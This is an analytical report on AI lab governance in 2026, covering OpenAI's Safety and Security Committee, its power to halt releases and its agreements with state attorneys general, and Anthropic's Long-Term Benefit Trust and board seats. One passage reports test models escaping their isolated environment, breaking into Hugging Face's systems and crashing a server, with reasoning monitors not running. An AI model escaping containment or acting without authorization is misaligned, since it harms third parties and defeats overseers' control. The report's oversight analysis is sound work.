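OpenAI defends the shared membership as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than outsiders would. But Kolter's arrangement suggests a better solution, since he receives the company board's information and has no vote there to defend.

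To address the overlap, the attorneys general required directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe in each role. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside counsel, so the company helps train the directors who supervise it. Training can remind directors which duty applies, but it can't remove the conflict. The conflict should be smaller on safety and security, since directors must put the mission first on either board. It is larger on matters such as lobbying or a sale of the company, where OpenAI Group's directors must also weigh investors' interests.

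The second, more substantial measure required that, within a year of the recapitalization, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. The MOU specifies "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, which could mean that an existing member had to leave OpenAI Group's board, while the Delaware summary requires only two such directors. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026).

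Jennings and Bonta defended the deal mainly by pointing to what it secured. Jennings said it required "primacy for safety and security" and let OpenAI remain a global innovator and one of the world's largest nonprofits. The nonprofit also gained free access to OpenAI Group's research, models and staff, and under paragraph 13 the nonprofit's own board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. Bonta's office stressed that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025).

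Their case is strong when the new structure is compared with the December 2024 plan, which gave the nonprofit none of its new rights over the board, but weaker when it is compared with the structure OpenAI already had. Legal experts told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but concluded that it plainly did not advance the mission. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the result was better than he had expected. He told Obsolete that the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission partly made up for the overlap, because it gave the attorneys general a continuing basis for enforcement.

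## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to halt a release

The nonprofit relies on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of its own directors, for control over model releases, which its six approval rights over OpenAI Group do not cover. Under the published terms, the SSC can stop a release even if OpenAI Group's chief executive and entire board want it. The extent of that power depends on two documents that OpenAI had not published by September 2026.

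### How an advisory committee gained a veto

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024 that its board had formed the committee to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions, with its first recommendations due within 90 days. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Altman, as chief executive, therefore helped review his own company's safety decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, whose research OpenAI described as mainly about AI safety and the robustness of machine learning systems, joined when he became a director.

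On 15 September 2024 the nonprofit's directors signed a unanimous written consent, a resolution that takes effect without a meeting if every director signs it. The safety committee's authority comes from this consent, according to the California Attorney General's MOU, which quotes one phrase from it. By the recapitalization, Altman and Taylor had left the committee. Kolter chaired it, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were members.

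Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the business through companies it controlled, so its board could enforce the safety committee's (SSC's) decisions. OpenAI Group now has its own board, and a committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over another. Paragraph 9 of the MOU therefore required the nonprofit and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security.

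| Document | What it contributes | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Written consent of 15 September 2024 | The committee's original authority | Only the phrase in the MOU |
| MOU, paragraphs 8 to 11 | Promises to California about the committee | Yes |
| Delaware's Statement of No Objection | Matching promises to Delaware | Yes |
| OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation | The rule that only the mission counts on safety | Yes |
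| Contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group | The "effective approval right" | No |

The committee's approval right is in a contract, whereas the nonprofit's veto over a merger is in OpenAI Group's certificate. The two parties to the contract can presumably agree to amend it, and nearly the same people direct both parties. The nonprofit must promptly give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendment, so at least one outsider should have a copy. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in place.

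### Overseeing, mitigating and halting

The consent makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls. This responsibility covers model development as well as deployment, so the committee can examine how OpenAI trains and tests a model long before anyone plans to sell it.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can also require the company to mitigate a risk, and it can stop a release. The MOU gives no examples of measures short of stopping a release, but they could include further tests, closer monitoring or a release to fewer customers.

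The committee can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, so an executive can't defeat a halt by showing that the model met those thresholds. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. Under that policy, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same power to halt a release among its own conditions.

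Not For Private Gain noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025. The framework therefore did not mention the committee's power to require mitigation, so an employee following the company's main safety policy would not have learned from it that the committee could overrule the result.

The MOU also leaves unclear what happens if the committee does nothing, because it describes the committee's power as both a right to approve releases and a power to halt them. If OpenAI Group must wait for approval, a committee that is short of time or information can hold up a release by not responding, but if the committee instead has a power to halt, the release goes ahead unless the committee acts. The MOU adds that the approval right should be "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization, but OpenAI has not published a description of that practice.

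The committee's power over training is even less certain. Its oversight covers development, but the strongest measure named in the MOU is halting a release. The committee could pause a training run if the MOU is read broadly enough to count a pause as a mitigation measure, but on a narrow reading it could only review the run, object, and later halt the release of the resulting model.

### What the chair can see

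Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of OpenAI Group. Kolter has held the position since before the recapitalization. He can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees but cannot vote. He also receives everything regularly shared with that board, and anything else it is sent about AI safety and security.

These rights keep Kolter only as well informed as OpenAI Group's directors, so if managers don't tell that company's board about an incident, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle him to hear of it. The consent or the contract may give the committee a broader right to demand information. The MOU does not require managers to report incidents directly to the committee or to send it a safety report before each release.

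### A rule against counting profit

The committee's members owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission when they act for the nonprofit, but OpenAI Group's directors have investors to consider. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for a clause in the certificate of incorporation that put the mission first in general. The certificate filed that October did so for one category of decision, "safety and security issues". On these, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

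Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost OpenAI Group $2 billion but give its researchers time to fix a flaw that criminals could use to attack hospitals' computers. The board of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh the lost money against the harm to patients, and could probably defend either choice. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider the investors' loss at all. They can consider the interests of customers who want the model sooner only to the extent that those interests are part of the mission to benefit humanity.

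Money can still influence the decision indirectly. A director might argue that the $2 billion would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. The rule seems to allow these arguments because they are about the mission, and OpenAI used similar ones to defend its restructuring. The rule therefore excludes investors' returns as an end in themselves, but a board that wants to release a model can probably find a reason that the rule permits.

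Proving a breach would also be difficult without a record of the directors' reasons. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would require the SSC to document its important decisions as it made them and show that it had considered only the mission. The MOU does not require this.

### Who decides what counts as safety

The mission-only rule and the committee's approval right both apply to "safety and security", which the MOU doesn't define. Releasing a model that can find unknown software flaws clearly falls within the term. Other decisions are harder to classify. Cutting a safety team's computing budget could be a safety decision or a financial one, and a military contract could be a sale or a security risk. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. Its 2025 assessment also called it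 regrettable that the mission-only rule does not expressly cover lobbying.

Whoever classifies a decision determines which rules apply to it. If the decision is classified as commercial, OpenAI Group's board can weigh profit and the committee has no approval right. Officers will usually make the first classification, because they decide what to send to the committee. The published documents don't specify who makes the final classification.

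The committee has one good argument under the MOU. Paragraph 8 counts "all actions and decisions" of SSC members "in their capacities as such" as safety and security issues, so the committee can bring a matter under the mission-only rule by acting on it. But members act in that capacity only while they stay within their authority, which the unpublished consent defines. An executive could therefore argue that the committee had exceeded its authority. If neither side gave way, a judge might have to decide.

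### If the committee orders a halt and management disagrees

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI Group plans to release a model on Monday that is within every threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The Friday before, the SSC orders a halt because it doubts that the company can detect misuse, and the chief executive disagrees.

| Question | Documented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Can the committee order the halt? | Yes, although the model passed | How many members must agree |
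| Must OpenAI Group obey? | The MOU required a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" | The contract's wording, its remedies and whether it is in force |
| Can management appeal? | The MOU provides no appeal | Whether the consent or the contract allows one |
| Who can replace the members? | The chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board | Which vote is needed, and whether members have fixed terms |
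| Who can reduce the committee's authority? | California must receive advance notice of any material change | Which vote is needed, and how many days' notice |
| Who can sue? | California's attorney general, for a breach of the MOU | Whether the committee can sue in its own name |

If the committee has five members and follows Delaware's default voting rules, two members could halt a release at a meeting attended by only three. The consent may set a different rule.

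The chief executive could argue that the dispute is about customer service or timing rather than safety, or offer a compromise, such as releasing the model to a hundred companies first. If neither worked, he could take the matter to OpenAI Group's board. Its directors would have to consider only the mission, and the MOU gives them no power to overrule the committee.

OpenAI Group could still release the model on Monday, though doing so would probably breach the contract. The nonprofit could then ask a court for an order, or replace OpenAI Group's directors with people who would withdraw the model. Both steps would normally need the nonprofit's full board, because a committee can do only what the board has authorized. A weekend is very little time for either step, so it matters whether the company needs the committee's approval or can release the model unless the committee objects.

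The nonprofit's board is also where a determined chief executive would have the best chance of reversing the halt. The board had eleven directors after Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still on the SSC with Kolter and Christiano, the other six directors, including Altman, had a majority on their own. Unless the consent or the bylaws prevent it, those six could replace the committee's members with directors who favored the release.

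The MOU would slow the six down only in replacing the chair, who must serve on the nonprofit's board but not on OpenAI Group's. Kolter and Christiano were the only directors who met that condition that September, so the six would have to promote Christiano, elect a new director or move one of the others off OpenAI Group's board. They would not have to notify California of new members, because paragraph 11 requires notice only of material changes to the committee's authority.

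Taking away the committee's authority would be harder. Under the MOU, the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt a release, so abolishing that power would breach the agreement even if the nonprofit gave notice. A smaller change, such as a higher voting requirement, might need only notice. That notice could be short, because the 21-day minimum applies to a separate list of changes that doesn't include the committee's authority. The state's right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense is limited to the same list.

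California's attorney general could sue the nonprofit if it broke these promises. Either attorney general could also argue under charity law that directors who replaced the committee to protect revenue had betrayed the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene as well if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Users and the general public have no right to enforce the MOU. An investor who sued over revenue lost to a halt would have a weak case, because OpenAI Group's certificate bars its directors from considering that loss.

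### Members, staff and known uses of the power

Christiano is the committee's newest known member. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a nonvoting observer on OpenAI Group's board, like Kolter. If the other three members have not changed, however, most SSC members are still directors who also serve on OpenAI Group's board.

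In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the AI industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. His appointment gives the committee a member who is openly worried about the models it reviews, but he can't order a halt alone unless the consent allows it.

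The committee seems to have few resources. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations. It could have asked for more help, since it has a right to free support from OpenAI Group's staff. When a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". He was right that the nonprofit is not meant to do the research itself, but he did not mention the committee's job of checking the company's work.

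The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. So the committee is more than a formality, and some form of review takes place before releases.

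He did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee had existed for two years by then, so both formal requests may date from before the MOU. An accepted request also does not show what would happen if management refused one.

Public accounts of later decisions rarely mention the committee. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. According to the report, which does not mention the committee, the company's own researchers raised the concerns. The committee may have been involved, but the delay is evidence only that OpenAI's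 managers will hold back a model themselves.

*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, described OpenAI's safety committee as having the final say on releases. It added that Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent security incidents.

The most serious of those incidents occurred during testing, not a release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents took part in the attack,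 and OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Those choices all concerned safety in model development, so they fell within the committee's oversight. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack. OpenAI said afterward that the SSC would oversee its investigation. The incident shows the limits of a power to stop releases, since these models did their damage before release. To prevent something similar, the committee would need prompt reports from inside the company and the authority to suspend a test.

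### Whether the terms were a real gain

Page Hedley, who helped organize the Not For Private Gain letters, told Obsolete that the two "silver linings" were the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to halt deployments. In the assessment he signed the following month, Not For Private Gain called the approval rights over safety the most important change from OpenAI's December 2024 proposal.

The SSC and its written consent existed a year before the agreements, when the nonprofit could apply the mission to every decision in the business. The new terms mostly preserve the committee's existing authority over a narrower field. But dissolving the committee would now break the nonprofit's promises to two states, whereas before October 2025 its board could have done so without telling anyone.

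At least for model releases, Kolter's testimony weakens Robert Weissman's objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer that nonprofit control was illusory. The doubts about staff and information are harder to answer, and the Hugging Face incident made them more pressing.

OpenAI could resolve several of the legal uncertainties by publishing the consent and the relevant parts of the contract, as Not For Private Gain has asked. Those documents should show what "safety and security" covers, whether the committee must approve a release in advance, and whether the nonprofit's full board can reverse a halt.

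## Anthropic's Trust reaches a board majority, 2024 to September 2026

From November 2024, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect three of the company's five directors. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*). By the end of May, one of the Trust's appointees had resigned, which brought their share of the sitting directors back to half.

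### Four directors in two years

| Date | Change on the board | Directors from the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2024 | Jay Kreps of Confluent joins, and Luke Muehlhauser leaves | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joins | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 |
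| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

*Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors* (Chowdhry, 2026) covered Liddell's arrival on 16 February, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen him. We infer by elimination that the Trust did. In its later notice about Narasimhan, Anthropic listed seven directors and wrote that the Trust's appointees were now a majority. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi hold seats that other stockholders elect, so the remaining four directors, including Liddell, must be the Trust's appointees.

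Kreps probably left the board in the second half of May 2026. Palazzolo's organization chart for The Information, *Anthropic*, still listed him as a director when it was last updated on 18 May. Loops presumes he had a conflict of interest.

### Was the majority late?

It depends on which promise you use. The four years that Anthropic allowed in 2023 ran until 24 May 2027, and the Trust beat that date by 13 months. But the company's fundraising had brought the schedule forward. Measured from the dates on which the Trust could first fill each seat, every appointment was slow:

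- Kreps arrived about eight months after the planned date for the first seat.
- Hastings arrived about ten months after the Trust gained its second seat.
- Liddell arrived about 15 months after it gained its third.

The Trust broke no rule, because the certificate gives it a right to elect directors and sets no deadline for using it. The trustees could also have elected a majority at any time after November 2024 if they had seen an emergency and had willing candidates. And it is reasonable to wait a few extra months for a better director.

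Because of the delay, Kreps was still the only director the Trust had chosen when Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025. If the other three had outvoted him on a safety question, the trustees would have had to find two new directors before they could respond. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* asked in 2024 why the first appointment had taken so long and how the Trust had selected Kreps. Anthropic's notices about the later directors describe their careers but not the search.

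On a board of five, the Trust's third director would have taken Daniela Amodei's seat. The company eventually solved this by enlarging the board to seven seats, which allowed the Trust to reach a majority without displacing her or anyone else.

### Only one original trustee remains

The Trust has five seats for the trustees who choose directors, and it has not had all five filled since Jason Matheny left in December 2023.

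| Date | Change among the trustees | In office afterward |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| 21 January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson leave | 3 |
| 9 July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

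Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Anthropic introduced Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, as someone who could help with AI's growing effect on the balance of power. Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist.

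Three trustees were in office when Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board. If the trustees decide by majority vote, two trustees were enough to choose the directors who gave the Trust its board majority.

One of those three, Cuéllar, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and the rule against owning equity doesn't remove that incentive. There is no public sign that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee. Anthropic's notice about Bernanke describes the trustees as independent of management and investors, and paid only for their time and service. Neither that notice nor Anthropic (2026), which announced Cuéllar's appointment, mentions a waiting period before a trustee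 can join the company.

The other worry is whether the trustees know enough about AI safety. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement lists it first among their fields, but since Christiano left, no trustee has made a career of AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair. People who have run large institutions may be very good at choosing directors and noticing when a board has become too deferential. They would find it harder to tell whether the board had misjudged a particular model, and would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers or hire advisers.

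### The certificate of September 2026

Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Loops described the result on 7 October. The board has seven seats:

| Who elects | Seats | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust, through Class T stock | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one empty seat |

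An amendment reduced the Trust's holding of Class T stock from 1,000 shares to one through a reverse split (a swap of many shares for fewer). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates the split to 17 September. The change does not affect control, because the class elects four directors however many shares it contains.

The removal of an older clause matters more. Earlier versions of the certificate referred to a list of decisions in the Investors' Rights Agreement, a private contract. Those decisions needed approval from either the director elected by preferred stockholders or 61% of all directors. On a full board of seven, 61% meant at least five directors, so the Trust's four would have needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis. Outsiders could not tell whether the list included, for example, dismissing the chief executive.

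According to loops, the clause is no longer in the certificate, so four votes should now be enough for ordinary board decisions. The certificate still gives the preferred stockholders' director one special role. If she does not approve certain new issues of stock, such as a new employee option plan, terms that protect existing investors against dilution take effect. Loops thinks the Investors' Rights Agreement probably gives her other powers too.

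### What one empty seat does

When all seven directors are in office, the Trust's four can outvote the other three. Since Kreps left, each group has had three directors. The certificate gives the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie, as long as he is also a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director.

Suppose the Trust's directors want to postpone a model and the other three want to release it.

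| Directors in office | For postponing | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 4 | 3 | The board postpones the release |
| Six | 3 | 3, plus Amodei's extra vote | The release goes ahead |

The extra vote also lets Amodei's side pass motions of its own. While the seat is empty and the board has six directors, he, Daniela Amodei and Razavi could approve a new safety policy over the objections of every director the Trust elected, even though the Trust controls a majority of the seats.

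In a vote on whether to dismiss Amodei, he would presumably have a conflict of interest and lose the extra vote. That wouldn't help the Trust's directors much, because an evenly split motion fails by default and he would keep his job.

The trustees can end this at any time by electing a fourth director. As the only holder of Class T stock, the Trust should be able to do so by written consent. The tie-break is therefore a weak threat if the trustees are paying attention and have a candidate ready, but a much stronger one if a dispute surprises them. Loops urged them to fill the seat, which had by then been empty for more than four months.

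Anthropic could also fix the weakness in the certificate, for example by letting the Trust's remaining directors cast four votes between them during a vacancy. Making the board larger wouldn't help if the Trust's majority remained a single seat.

### Notice of a transfer, but no vote on a release

Class T stock lets the Trust elect and remove its own directors and entitles it to advance notice of some major steps. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of Anthropic's shares.

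The notice is useful mainly because the trustees can appoint and replace directors. Suppose Anthropic plans to give another company a copy of its best model. Once that company has the files, no vote can reliably get them back. If the trustees hear about the plan beforehand, they can ask the board to stop it. They can also fill the empty seat and replace any of their directors who won't act. Four directors could then cancel the transfer. The trustees can't cancel it themselves, because they have a right to notice but no right to give or withhold consent.

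An ordinary release probably doesn't trigger the notice. When customers use Claude over the internet, Anthropic keeps control of the model's files, so it hasn't transferred the model in the usual sense. For releases, the trustees depend on the safety reports that Anthropic promised them in its policy, which the company can revise more easily than its certificate.

The certificate gives the Trust no direct vote on whether to release a model. The Trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, through the directors it elects, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to stop them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or setting strategy.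 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can order a halt to a particular release.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence", with a majority of directors accountable to the Trust as well as to stockholders. The case for this design is that directors learn far more about the business than part-time trustees do, and that a committee that had to approve every release might approve them all by habit. The drawback is that the Trust may act too slowly. If a release is planned for the next morning, the trustees have to persuade or replace several people before anyone with authority can stop it, and by then customers may already be using the model.

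### Why the certificate pointed to two private agreements

Nothing in the September certificate lets other stockholders override the Trust. The only way that loops found to eliminate Class T stock is to convert it into ordinary common stock, which requires the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. If the stockholders' votes are needed in addition to the trustees' agreement, that would partly explain the clause that puzzled Zach Stein-Perlman in 2024, since a high threshold still has a purpose if it stops the trustees from giving up their stock on their own.

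But the failsafe described in 2023 by Anthropic and by Morley and colleagues did not need the trustees' consent. If it still exists, it is probably in the Trust Agreement, and an amendment to that agreement could replace all the trustees without changing the certificate.

The Trust doesn't have to make public filings, as loops points out, so stockholders could in principle rewrite the trustees' terms without outsiders finding out.

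It also remains unclear whether the Voting Agreement limits the Trust's choice of directors. The certificate restricts transfers of Class T stock but exempts the Trust's "entry into the Voting Agreement", which implies that the Trust has signed it or may do so. If the agreement required the Trust to choose from a list approved by Anthropic's managers, the Trust would still formally elect four of seven directors, but the managers could veto any candidate. There is no evidence of such a term, but ruling it out would require seeing the agreement.

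Loops called on Anthropic to publish both agreements immediately, arguing that the company's stated purpose gives the public an interest in knowing who controls its models. The case is strong because the certificate is so favorable to the Trust. A reader who sees only that document would conclude that nobody can remove the trustees' power against their will, which could be badly wrong. OpenAI at least has to give California's attorney general the private contract behind its safety committee, but no published term requires Anthropic to give any official a copy of its Trust Agreement.

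Anthropic might reasonably want to keep some investors' details confidential, but it could redact those and still publish the rules for amending the Trust and choosing directors. It gave no reason for withholding them in its 2023 account of the Trust. The closest thing to a reply is still a 2024 prediction by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, that more would be disclosed. Loops thought the stock market listing might finally make the agreements public, and did not much mind a delay of a month or two.

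## OpenAI after the agreements: court evidence, deadlines and a draft listing, 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit promised in its memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the California Attorney General (2025) that by 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization, a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI Group also had to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, so its first report was due at about the same time. Anthropic's certificate, by contrast, sets no date by which the Trust must fill its board seats.

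In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked 20 of the commitments against the public record.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit still holds its Class N stock; both headquarters are in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The safety committee's contract; meetings with the attorney general |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protecting teenagers; board committees made up of independent directors |
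| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Putting the mission first on safety; support for the nonprofit; an independent majority |
| Not yet due | 2 | The second nonprofit-only director; the mission report |

"Presumed" here mostly means that the group saw no sign of a breach but couldn't confirm compliance. Its members had opposed the restructuring, so their five findings of compliance are probably safe to accept, while their three "potentially noncompliant" verdicts need more scrutiny.

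### Who sits on each board

OpenAI listed eleven directors of the nonprofit in early November 2026. It does not publish a matching list for OpenAI Group, but its notices about individual directors imply this division:

| Boards | Directors |
|---|---|
| Both | Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince |
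| Nonprofit only | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano |

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors make up OpenAI Group's entire board. The other two were serving only on the nonprofit's board before the deadline, but it is less clear whether OpenAI met the exact terms of its promise. The MOU called for a "current" director besides Kolter, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed it. OpenAI's own page raises the same problem, because OpenAI promised there that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board. That sentence was still on the page, in the future tense, after the deadline.

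The OpenAI Foundation linked Christiano's appointment to its commitments to the two attorneys general in its notice about him, without claiming that the appointment fulfilled this particular one. Not For Private Gain read the promise in 2025 as one that a new director could satisfy, and urged OpenAI to appoint someone with relevant expertise. A letter from California accepting the appointment would settle whether it fulfills the commitment. The state would have little reason to object, because an outsider has no earlier decisions at the company to defend.

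Christiano's vote also allows the nonprofit's board to overrule the narrowest majority on OpenAI Group's board. At closing, it could not have done so if everyone attended and voted the same way on both boards. OpenAI Group now has nine directors, so its closest vote is five to four. The four who lost could join Kolter and Christiano to win six to five on the nonprofit's board, which could then replace some of the company's directors. Without Christiano, the nonprofit's vote would be tied at five each. The nonprofit still can't overrule six of the company's nine directors if they agree.

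He also remained a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

OpenAI describes every director except Altman as independent. The OpenAI Foundation's notice about Vélez and Vince covers their careers and philanthropy but doesn't mention that their companies are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that OpenAI Group had set up the audit, compensation and nominating committees the MOU requires, or of who sat on them.

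### The mission report and the private contracts

OpenAI Group had published no mission report by early September 2026. In late November, the OpenAI Foundation's news list showed grants and new directors but no mission report. That is only weak evidence that the report was late, because the company, not the nonprofit, owes it and would probably publish it on its own website. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), an earlier statement, described how the nonprofit was starting to use its money, so it does not count as the mission report.

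A report that meets the deadline might still reveal little. The MOU requires it to "demonstrate" progress toward the mission but doesn't specify its contents or require an outside check. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, including how it interprets "safety and security", whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers, and how it would carry out the OpenAI Charter's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival. That promise was still on OpenAI's website in September. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office had called the Charter "one of the key concessions", but the company's certificate of incorporation does not include the Charter.

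The contract that gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right was still private in September, as was the Support and Services Agreement, which requires OpenAI Group to supply the nonprofit with staff and technology. Not For Private Gain doubted that this support was adequate, partly because the nonprofit still had no chief executive. But the company only has to provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs, and outsiders don't know what the nonprofit's directors have asked for.

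### Did safety come before profit?

The most serious of the three doubtful verdicts concerns the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain relied mainly on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has admitted that its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

The group also compared two safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of capability in certain dangerous fields. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. The newer policy has no such commitment, largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, and makes outside testing optional.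 Yet under SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties for breaking the newer policy but not the older one.

The older policy also specified no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI then judged that its forthcoming Astra model had critical abilities in cyber operations. It paused some training and testing, and on 18 August promised new safeguards and a revised framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later, before updating the framework.

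These facts are good evidence of poor preparation, but they don't show that OpenAI Group's directors broke the rule. The rule governs what directors may consider, and directors who think only of the mission can still make a bad decision or never hear about the problem. Proving a breach would require board minutes, emails or testimony showing that revenue influenced a particular choice, and the attorneys general can demand such records.

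Bonta said in October 2025 that his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI". Not For Private Gain's review a year later mentions no enforcement action by either attorney general. If California sued under the MOU, the case would appear on the San Francisco Superior Court docket. A private warning would be harder to find. Outsiders could use California's public records law to request letters and the agendas of OpenAI's meetings with Bonta's office, though the state may withhold investigation files.

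### What Musk's lawsuit revealed

OpenAI's directors testified in Musk's federal lawsuit in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the company's leadership and undo its conversion to a for-profit business, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

The settlement with the two states had not ended Musk's case. His lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The MOU supports him to a limited extent, since under paragraph 23 its terms do not determine either party's rights in any other litigation. Bonta's agreement not to object was not a ruling that the restructuring was lawful.

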